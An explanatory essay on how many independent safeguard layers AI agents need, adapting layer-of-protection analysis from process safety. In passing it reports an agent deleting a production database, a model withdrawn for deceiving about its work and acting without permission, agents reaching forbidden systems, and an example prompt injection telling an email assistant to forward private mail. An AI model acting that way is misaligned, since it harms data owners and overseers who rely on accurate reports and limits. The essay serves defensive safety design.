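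The screen on incoming content looks for planted instructions in files, web pages and other tool results. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to what the agent reads, but the content still goes through. In the Process Safety Leadership Group's terms, this is detection without action. In a similar case, the group gives no credit as a layer to software that helps an operator track tank movements, but allows it to count towards the operator's reliability. A warning probably makes the agent more reliable, but whether the harmful action happens still depends on whether the agent heeds it.

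The judge counts as a control layer. It checks shell commands, web requests, actions by outside tools and file operations beyond the project folder. Its default instructions contain more than twenty blocking rules, including rules against mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and running production deployments. A command it blocks does not run. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the judge can also block the handover. If it allows the handover, it checks the second agent's commands, but it can only attach a warning to the results that come back. These checks all use the same judge, so they extend one layer to more routes without adding another.

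The judge's two stages look like a pair of layers. But since the second can only release what the first has flagged, a harmful action gets through if the first stage misses it or if the second releases it:

miss rate of the pair = m + (1 − m) × r,

where *m* is the first stage's miss rate and *r* is the share of correctly flagged harmful actions that the second stage releases. If both are 10%, the pair misses 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%. Two independent layers with the same rates would miss 1%.

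Whatever the value of *r*, the two stages together can't miss fewer harmful actions than the first stage alone. They therefore count as one layer, in which the second stage reduces false alarms. Anthropic's published rates by stage imply that the second stage released about one in nine of the harmful actions the first had caught. To get two layers, Anthropic would need the second stage to examine every action and be able to block actions on its own. Even then, both stages would use the same model and read the same transcript.

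The formula also applies to a guard that Microsoft is building for its own agent. The guard will score the risk of each proposed action, let low-risk actions run and send the rest to a person. At present every write goes to a person, but with the guard in place, a harmful write that it scores as low-risk will run without reaching one. The guard may well be worth having because it spares people many requests, but it leaves the number of layers at one.

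The remaining candidate is the return to a person. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is present. This rule depends entirely on the judge, so it adds no layer against a single action the judge misses. If the judge lets a deletion through, the deletion isn't counted and nobody is notified.

Stopping an agent after three blocked actions helps when the agent keeps trying. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. For ten attempts it is about 65%. The three-block limit keeps the chance closer to 27%, although real attempts at the same action are unlikely to be independent.

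Auto mode therefore provides one layer that can stop a destructive shell command, however many parts the diagram shows. Consistent with this, Anthropic does not offer auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Instructions, second opinions and logs

A system prompt is the standing text that tells an agent how to behave, and owners often use it to forbid dangerous actions. The equivalent for people is a written operating procedure. The Process Safety Leadership Group ruled that no procedure can be a layer by itself because it can neither identify a hazard nor act on it. A procedure helps by improving the performance of whoever follows it, and the same is true of a system prompt.

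A model judge qualifies as a control layer because separate software withholds the command when the verdict is negative, so the agent's cooperation isn't needed. The judge still qualifies if it is sometimes wrong, though its errors affect its miss rate. Specialists from Amazon and SANS take a stricter view, writing that "the model is never the control," as Help Net Security reports. Taken literally, this seems too strong, since it would disqualify every judge that works from a prompt.

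Asking an agent to check its own work doesn't add a control layer. The Process Safety Leadership Group treats an operator's checks on their own work as part of that operator's basic reliability. The five safety checks in Azure SRE Agent's instructions were self-checks of this kind, and they failed when the agent's judgement failed.

Suppose the owner of the booking service sends each proposed command to the same language model twice, with differently worded questions, and blocks the command if either answer is negative. Under the simple version of the chemical engineers' test, the two checks count as one layer because they share a model. The arrangement does avoid the fault in auto mode's two stages, since each check can block a command by itself.

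The Process Safety Leadership Group suggests asking why a checker would spot an error that the person who did the task missed. It grades the dependency between the two from complete to low, and asks for a separate answer for each type of error. One of its examples is a checker who may confirm that a valve is closed without realizing it is the wrong valve, because they relied on the first person to pick it.

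The same thing could happen with the booking database. Suppose someone has labelled the live database "old" by mistake, and the agent proposes to delete it. A judge that sees only the label will approve, and so will the same model given a reworded question, so the two checks are completely dependent for this error. A different model might catch a mistake in the first one's reasoning, but it can't correct a label that both of them read. A fixed rule that checks whether any customer has used the database in the past hour has much lower dependency, because it uses information the judges never had, and it would add more protection against this error than a third, fourth or fifth model.

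The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that a check triggered by completing a task won't catch a task the operator forgot. A gate on tool calls has the same limitation. If the agent should copy the database before changing it and doesn't, there is no copy call for the gate to examine.

At best, a log that nobody reads only detects problems. The 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored before the market opened did much the same. Reading the log occasionally doesn't make it count as a layer, because the Process Safety Leadership Group gives no credit for ad hoc checks. If the owner connects the log to a circuit breaker, they form a limiting layer, but only against a slow loss. The log is still worth keeping, because nobody can audit the other layers without records.

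Two of the four safeguards on the owner's original list, the instructions and the log, don't count as control layers. The judge counts if it covers every route to the database and its miss rate is low enough. The backup counts against permanent data loss if the agent's credentials don't give access to it and somebody has practised restoring it. If both meet these conditions, the owner has two layers against permanent data loss and one against a leak.

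### Partial credit

One objection is that almost no safeguard for AI agents would meet these criteria if they were applied strictly. Auto mode counts as only one layer, and even that is doubtful because it misses 17% of real harmful actions, which is only about a sixfold reduction, although it did better on artificial ones. Most other safeguards also share something with each other or with the agent. The judge may come from the same company as the agent, the approval screen may run on the same software as the judge, and one cloud account may hold everything. An owner who counts strictly might conclude that agents can't be given access to anything important, or that the criteria are useless and can be ignored.

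Chemical plant engineers faced the same difficulty long before it arose with model judges. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent. Their components are separate except for a shared power supply, a shared part of an instrument circuit, or a shared location where one fire could destroy both layers.

*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that treating partly dependent layers as independent may be too optimistic, while giving them no credit is pessimistic because they do reduce the risk somewhat. The Process Safety Leadership Group accepts either of two approaches. The simpler one gives no separate credit to a layer that shares a component with another layer or with the cause. The more detailed one allows some credit but requires the analyst to examine how each part could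 fail. If the layer shares parts with the control system whose failure started the incident, the credit can't exceed a factor of ten. An analyst who is in doubt about a cross-check should claim no credit for it.

That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants credit for a layer, and experience supports this. When HSE reviewed early studies of overfill protection after Buncefield, it found that some analysts had counted the benefit of human tasks twice, assumed too little human error, and ignored common causes of failure. These mistakes all make a plant look safer than it is. The people who count layers around an agent will often be the people who want to deploy it, so they have a similar temptation to overstate its safety.

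For AI safeguards, the credit should come from measurement. If a full layer is one that reduces risk tenfold, the credit for the second layer is

credit = log₁₀(1 ÷ second layer's miss rate on what the first has missed).

A second layer that misses 10% of what reaches it gets a credit of 1, meaning one full layer. A layer that misses half gets about 0.3, so it would take more than three of them to equal a full layer, provided each caught half of what had passed all the earlier ones.

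Until someone has made that measurement, the cautious choice is not to count a layer that shares a model, a credential or a source of information with another. The owner can still keep such a layer, but can't count it toward the number required for the possible damage. A warning, a well-written system prompt or a second reading by the same model may prevent a good deal of harm, and chemical engineers keep such aids in place without counting them.

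Any credit the owner measures applies only to the models, prompts and permissions tested. A company can replace the model behind a judge in an afternoon, while a valve in a fuel depot may stay the same for years. Under AIChE's management of change, the owner would have to repeat the measurement after such a replacement before relying on the credit again.

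## How many layers a given level of damage calls for

After counting the layers around an operation, the owner still has to decide whether there are enough of them. Layer of protection analysis, the method from chemical plants, answers this with a division:

allowed joint miss rate = tolerable yearly frequency of the harm ÷ yearly frequency without protection.

The tolerable frequency is how often the owner could accept the harm. The frequency without protection is how often the agent would cause it if there were no layers. Dividing the first by the second gives the largest share of harmful actions that all the layers together may let through.

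Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes the same steps for a chemical plant. Engineers calculate the risk reduction needed to meet a target frequency, then convert it into a probability that the safety system fails when needed. For a gate around an agent, this probability is the miss rate.

The method is deliberately rough. According to AIChE's *LOPA*, engineers estimate each quantity only to the nearest power of ten and consider one cause and one consequence at a time. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* adds that the arithmetic is valid only if they follow the method's strict rules on what counts as a layer.

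### Four layers for the booking database

Suppose the operations agent would mistakenly delete the live booking database twice a year if nothing stopped it, and the owner could tolerate one permanent loss in 1,000 years. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a service like this one. The allowed joint miss rate is

0.001 ÷ 2 = 0.0005,

so the layers may let through one mistaken deletion in 2,000. If each layer misses 10% and the layers fail independently, three of them let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is twice the allowance and would mean losing the database once in 500 years. Four let through 0.0001, or one loss in 5,000 years. The owner therefore needs four.

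A tolerance of one loss in 1,000 years means a 0.1% chance of loss in any one year, or about 1% over a decade. That is a fairly ordinary level of caution about something that could end the business, even for a company that will probably not last fifty years.

For other miss rates, the number of layers is

log(allowed joint miss rate) ÷ log(miss rate of each layer), rounded up.

The owner would need five layers if each missed 17% of harmful actions, as auto mode's judge did on real ones, and eleven if each missed half. All these counts assume that the layers fail independently. The owner would need more if measured joint miss rates showed that the layers tend to fail together.

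Now suppose the cloud provider keeps every deleted database for 30 days, and the agent's credentials don't allow it to shorten that period. A mistaken deletion then causes about an hour of downtime. If the owner can accept one such interruption a year, the allowed joint miss rate is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and one layer that misses 10% is more than enough, because it would let through one mistaken deletion every five years.

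The owner should still repeat the division for permanent loss, because the undo can fail too. With a single 10% gate in front of it, deletions get through 0.2 times a year, so the undo must fail in no more than one in 200 cases (0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005). A holding period run by the provider might well be that reliable, since the software is simple and the main danger is that nobody notices the loss for 30 days. Staff would notice a missing booking database by the next morning, but they might not notice a missing archive for months, so the same undo would be much less useful for the archive.

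The required number changes slowly as the inputs change. This table gives the number of independent 10% layers for a range of inputs.

| Mistaken deletions a year without protection | Tolerance of one loss in 10 years | One in 100 years | One in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A tenfold error in either input changes the required number of layers by one. That is tolerable for a rough method, though an extra layer of human approval is a significant burden on the approvers.

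An owner has to add up the causes of a failure before comparing the total with the tolerance, and it is easy to make the mistake of assessing each cause separately. Suppose mislabelled databases cause one mistaken deletion a year, and an agent's hurry to free disk space causes another. Assessed separately, each cause allows a joint miss rate of 0.001, which three layers would meet. But with three layers, each cause would destroy the database once in 1,000 years, so the two together would destroy it once in 500 years, which is twice the tolerated rate.

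### Reliability standards from other industries

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these bands:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
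| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that, after the Buncefield explosion, a task group suggested layer of protection analysis as a more consistent way to choose among these levels. The booking database's allowance of 0.0005 (0.05%) falls in level 3. The owner could in principle replace the four ordinary layers with one level 3 function, but the standard also sets demanding requirements for how engineers design, test and document such a function. Auto mode's miss rates on real harmful actions and dangerous commands are too high even for level 1.

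For functions used more often, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. The booking example, with two demands a year, strictly belongs in this group. For a model judge, though, the share of demands it fails on is still the better measure, because a judge that misreads one command hasn't broken down and may well judge the next one correctly.

Under *Control systems*, guidance from the British regulator HSE, an ordinary control system becomes safety-related if its owner claims a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour (about one failure in eleven years) to show that a risk is tolerable. By analogy, an owner who enters "one mistaken deletion in 50 years" as an AI agent's frequency without protection is using the agent as a safety system and should have the evidence to justify that.

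Under CS 25.1309, the European certification rule for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure (typically one that would kill many people and destroy the aircraft) must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The American rule has the same two parts. Regulators take "extremely improbable" to mean about once in a billion flight hours. According to their guidance, experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those due to the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate among them.

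The owner of the booking service could use the same method of dividing a total tolerance among possible accidents. If ten different accidents could each end the company, a total tolerance of one in 1,000 years leaves one in 10,000 years for each, and the database then needs five layers. The single-failure rule is a separate constraint. It would rule out protecting the database with only one gate, however low its miss rate, because one wrong setting could be enough to lose everything. It would also rule out PocketOS's use of one volume for both data and backups.

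Nuclear engineers require plants to have different kinds of protection. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, which an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1996 as INSAG-10, sets out five levels of defence. The right-hand column of this table is only an analogy.

| Level | Purpose in a nuclear plant | Rough equivalent for the booking database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | The agent's credential can't delete live databases |
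| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | A gate refuses an unusual command and alerts staff |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | The provider holds deleted data for 30 days |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Another company keeps a separate copy |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material | Staff can take and honour bookings on paper |

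Each level deals with the failure of the one before it. Four gates in front of the delete command would all be at the same level, so an agent that deleted the data by another route would bypass them all, even if they satisfied the calculation. The day PocketOS's founder spent rebuilding bookings by hand was unplanned level 5 work.

### The argument for proportionate depth

Behind the calculation is an argument with four premises:

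1. Every safeguard misses some harmful actions.
2. A further layer catches some of what the others miss.
3. The worse a harm is, the less often its owner can accept it.
4. Every layer costs something in delay, money or blocked work.

An operation should have just enough layers to make the harm acceptably rare, so operations that could do more damage should have more layers.

The published miss rates leave little doubt about the first premise. The second premise is less certain because layers may share weaknesses. For this reason, Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the research arm of the British regulator, warns that layer of protection analysis is not well suited to complex systems. An agent and its gates are probably such a system.

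Courts already expect more care where the harm would be worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes negligence law as weighing the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. It cites an Australian case, *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones*, for the principle that the care required rises with the magnitude of the danger.

How fast the number of layers should grow depends on how quickly the owner's tolerance falls. Suppose the owner accepts an average loss of $2,000 a year from each kind of accident. Losing a $2 million database is then tolerable once in 1,000 years, and an unnecessary restart that costs $20 is tolerable 100 times a year. For independent layers that each miss 10%, the number required is

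log₁₀(yearly frequency without protection × damage ÷ accepted yearly loss), rounded up.

For the database this is log₁₀(2 × $2,000,000 ÷ $2,000), or 3.3, which rounds up to four layers, as before. Each tenfold increase in damage adds one layer. If the agent restarts the service every night and one restart in ten is unnecessary, it makes about 37 unnecessary restarts a year, well under 100, so the restart needs no layer.

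An average loss understates the danger of accidents that a company would not survive. The tolerated likelihood of such accidents should fall faster than the damage rises, so the formula gives the minimum number of layers.

### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody has agreed on a tolerable frequency. For the risk of death, *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's safety regulator, suggests an upper limit of one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. No regulator has issued anything comparable for lost databases. But owners can set their own limit, as AIChE notes chemical companies do when they use this method, and two managers whose tolerances differ by a factor of ten will disagree by only one layer. This works well as long as the owner bears the loss. When PocketOS lost its data, much of the harm fell on car rental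 offices that had no say in what was tolerable. An owner in that position shouldn't set the limit alone.

Another objection is that an agent's error rate isn't stable the way a pump's failure rate is. OpenAI found in 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so an agent that is safe on a ten-minute job can be careless on a ten-hour one. Newer models can also be worse than older ones. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of this.

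The owner can account for some of this with a pessimistic estimate. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after *N* tasks without an accident, the true rate is probably below 3 in *N* (with about 95% confidence). If the agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a mistaken deletion and does 20,000 a year, the upper limit is six mistaken deletions a year. The allowed joint miss rate is then 0.001 ÷ 6, or about 0.00017, and four layers are still enough. The record restarts with a new model. After 1,000 clean tasks, the limit is 60 mistaken deletions a year, which requires five layers.

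A newly installed model should probably have one more layer than a well-tried one, at least for the operations that could do the most damage. But the rule of thumb assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so a clean record on short jobs is poor evidence about long ones.

Some losses may seem unacceptable at any frequency. A tolerable frequency of zero requires a joint miss rate of zero, which no number of layers can achieve. The consistent response is to remove the agent's ability to cause the loss. The owner of the booking service could do this easily by giving the agent a credential that cannot delete anything. If the company decides that the agent must have the ability after all, it has accepted some frequency of loss, even if nobody has written it down, and it is better to discuss the number openly. In a 2024 discussion of how to argue that an AI system is safe, Anthropic accepts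 that a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible and ideally aims for a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

The hardest objection is that adversaries do not act at a fixed frequency. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, cites a Google study in which malicious attempts to plant instructions in public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An estimate of attacks per year could therefore be out of date within months. Adversaries can also keep trying. Four independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts let through one in 10,000, but somebody who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also have good reason to choose the actions that the layers are most likely to miss.

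The calculation fails here, so it makes sense to leave out the frequency. McKerchar recommends assuming that an attacker will at some point control the model, then limiting the damage with controls that operate outside it. An owner who takes this view would count only layers that work regardless of what the model outputs, such as least privilege and containment. Several of the rules below leave out the frequency or replace it with something easier to observe.

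### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

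Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming email, can see the whole inbox and can send messages. A spam email could contain instructions to forward private messages to the sender. The owner can prevent this with any one of three restrictions: letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or limiting whom it can write to unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's combination of properties may also change partway through a session, for instance if it reads the internet first and then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

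The rule needs no frequencies, and an owner can apply it on the day the agent is designed. Unlike the calculation, it also avoids the objection about adversaries, because removing one link blocks the whole chain however often someone tries.

The weakness of Meta's Rule of Two is that it grades the session and not the operation. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent that can access and change production systems satisfies the rule as long as filters keep untrustworthy data out. Meta presents this as a way to work at scale with few human interventions, but such an agent could still delete a production database by mistake. By all accounts, nobody had planted anything for the PocketOS agent to read, so the rule could have allowed what it did. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the things the rule does not cover, yet its diagram labels any overlap of two properties "Safe",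 according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

For the booking service, the rule doesn't distinguish a $20 restart from a $2 million loss. The service's logs contain names and messages that customers have typed, so an agent that reads them is processing untrustworthy input. The agent also has access to the live system and can change it. With all three properties, it would need supervision even to restart the service. If the owner strips customers' text out of the logs, the agent has only two properties, and the rule no longer requires supervision for anything, including the deletion. Azure SRE Agent's rule for reads, writes and deletes is cruder in other ways, but it would separate the log read from the deletion.

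McKerchar points out that the agents companies want tend to need all three properties. For these agents, he suggests letting safe and frequent actions through automatically and keeping human approval for rare and irreversible ones, so the level of control again depends partly on the damage an individual operation could do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too readily, override its output and stop it.

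The article sets a minimum number of human reviewers in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law may lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

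Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The article's strengths are that it is binding and that it makes oversight depend on autonomy and context as well as risk, since the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. It also requires two separate verifications, which is similar to requiring two control layers and writing their independence into the law.

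For everything else, "commensurate" leaves the number to the organisation. The larger problem is that the duty depends on what the system is used for. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. An agent that keeps a booking service running isn't on the list, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to its delete tool even if a deletion would ruin the company and strand thousands of customers. A recruitment system that can only sort applications for a person to read would generally be covered, though its mistakes are often easier to reverse. The Act's categories suit its main aim of protecting people's health, safety and rights, but a company can't use them to rank operations by blast radius.

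The exemption for police and border authorities conflicts more directly with the principle that greater potential damage calls for more layers. A false match by the police may lead to an arrest, while one at a shop may lead to an awkward conversation. If lawmakers use the exemption, the second check could be dropped where a mistake does more harm.

### Safeguards graded by what a model can do

AI developers generally grade safeguards by a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks from their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a High capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Our updated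 Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the scheme to risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Like blast radius, this condition takes into account whether harm can be reversed.

Under this scheme, OpenAI in August 2026 required its strictest security for all work involving its Astra models because they might have reached the Critical level in cyber security. A significant number of training and evaluation runs stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring rules also depend on a model's capability. They cover all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. After OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical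 level, it extended the rules to every use of Astra with tools.

Grading by capability makes sense for a developer that can't predict which routes a model will find and so has reason to tighten all the controls around it at once. It also takes only one assessment per model, whereas grading individual operations takes thousands.

For the owner of a booking service, the framework can require too many layers or too few. It would put a very capable model that can only read logs under the strictest regime, even though that model needs few layers. It might require none for a modest model with an account-wide token, which needs several. The type of safeguard can also be wrong for the operation. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they should pause the activity. An hour may be quick enough to stop an agent that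 is slowly working its way through a network, but it is too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

OpenAI seems to be moving towards a standard that combines capability and access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and its access. Access is much closer to blast radius than capability is. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), written for its customers, goes further and warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take.

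The November post also treats alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) as a layer, and OpenAI relies on it more as models gain wider access. Under the test from chemical plants, alignment can't be a layer because it depends on the model itself. Instead, it lowers the yearly frequency without protection, the other part of the calculation. A well-aligned agent might propose 0.2 mistaken deletions a year instead of two, and the owner could then manage with three layers. Treating alignment as a fourth layer as well would count the same improvement twice.

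Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants the US Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capability. In late November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before each new threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Rules like these could reduce the danger from the most capable models, but a company deciding how to protect its database would still need a rule of its own.

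### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and stress that the argument applies to deployment in a given context. The burden of proof rightly falls on the person who wants to run the system.

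On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, though OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached systems they were not supposed to access.

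According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. They recommend that testers repeatedly try to break out of the isolated environment, that records be kept where an agent can't alter them, and that an alert system be able to pause a run automatically. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. That last provision is good because safety doesn't depend on someone responding to the alert.

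By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as part of its process. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement the cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

A safety case can cover almost anything that matters to an operation, including the damage, the routes, the evidence for each layer, and the ways in which layers might fail together. It is the only one of these rules that could include the whole calculation. But it has no built-in threshold, so two competent reviewers could read the same case and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Without a stated frequency, neither could show the other was wrong.

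OpenAI's version also applies to a whole training run rather than a single operation. A run may include millions of tool calls, some trivial and some dangerous, and the safety case permits or stops all of them together. The guidelines cover only training, so a model could pass every veto and then go to a customer who gives it an account-wide token. For the booking service, a more useful safety case would be a page or two about the delete tool, with the two inputs to the division, the layers on each route and the date somebody last tested them.

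The owner of the booking service would find the yearly frequency without protection hardest to estimate, because working safeguards hide it. It would help to adopt thezvi's suggestion for OpenAI's guidelines, which is to count a misalignment incident from the moment of intent or attempt, even if a safeguard prevents the action. If the owner recorded every deletion, whether a gate blocked it or let it through, and checked which were real mistakes, a year of records could replace the guess of two with a measured number.

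## How to tell whether layers fail independently

The calculation that gave the booking database four layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. If they tend to miss the same harmful actions, they could let through a hundred times as many as the calculation assumes. The owner can find some of this risk by checking whether the layers share parts. For gates around an agent, the owner can also measure it by testing every layer on the same harmful actions and counting how many get past all of them.

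### The joint miss rate of two layers

For any two layers that receive the same actions,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' own miss rates and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that the formula is exact. If the layers fail independently, φ is zero and only the product remains. If they tend to miss the same actions, φ is positive.

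Suppose two layers each have a 10% miss rate. If they fail independently, their joint miss rate is 1%. If their misses have a correlation of φ, the joint rate is 1% plus φ times 9%. A weak correlation of 0.1 therefore nearly doubles the joint rate to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 4.6%.

Correlation matters even more for better layers. If two layers each miss 1% of cases, both will miss the same case about one time in 10,000 if they are independent, but about eleven times in 10,000 if their correlation is 0.1. An owner therefore has more reason to check for correlated failures when both layers are excellent than when both are mediocre.

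A low φ can also be misleading, because φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 1% and the other misses 50%, φ can't exceed about 0.1. At that value, every action the better layer misses also gets past the worse one, so the worse layer adds nothing. The joint miss rate itself is a safer measure.

### The beta factor

Engineers who install duplicate equipment often describe common causes with a beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it as the chance that a common cause takes out the other channels too, citing the safety standard IEC 61508. For control layers, it is the share of one layer's misses that come from a cause which defeats all the layers at once. If *N* layers each have miss rate *p* and beta factor *β*, then roughly

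joint miss rate = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ᴺ.

The first term doesn't depend on the number of layers. If the booking database's four layers each miss 10% and have a beta factor of 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is less than 0.01%. Together, the four layers miss about 1%, roughly 100 times more than if they were independent, and a fifth layer would make almost no difference. To stay within the allowed joint miss rate of 0.0005 (0.05%), the owner needs a beta factor of 0.4% or less.

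The model crudely assumes that a common cause defeats every layer, but it still shows why removing one shared weakness can be worth more than adding a layer. For gates, that weakness might be an administrator's account that can switch them all off, or a wrong label on a live database.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that different people write to the same specification. They gave each input a difficulty, meaning the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. They proved that programs chosen at random fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult. For two programs,

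joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty.

A variance is never negative, so uneven difficulty can only raise the joint failure rate.

The same reasoning applies to model judges. Suppose each judge misses 5% of 900 easy harmful actions and 55% of 100 hard ones, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Suppose also that no judge's verdict on an action affects another's.

| Judges | Easy actions that all of them miss | Hard actions that all of them miss | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if misses multiplied |
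|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 30.3 | 3.3% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 0.9% | 0.01% |

The first two judges catch nearly all the easy actions, so each extra judge works almost entirely on hard ones and misses more than half of them.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. It showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. In theory, the programs could even fail together less often than if they failed independently.

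In the example, suppose the owner adds a rule layer to one judge, and the rule layer misses 10% of the easy actions and 10% of the hard ones. It lets through 10 of the judge's 100 misses, so the joint miss rate is 1%, the rate expected if the two layers fail independently. If the rule layer missed only 5% of the hard actions and slightly more than 10% of the easy ones, the joint miss rate would be about 0.75%. The best layer to add to a judge is therefore one that catches more of the actions the judge tends to miss, even if its overall miss rate is no lower than that of the alternatives.

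### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1980s some engineers already relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly.

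Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

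Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 inputs with multiple failures, a tenth as many.

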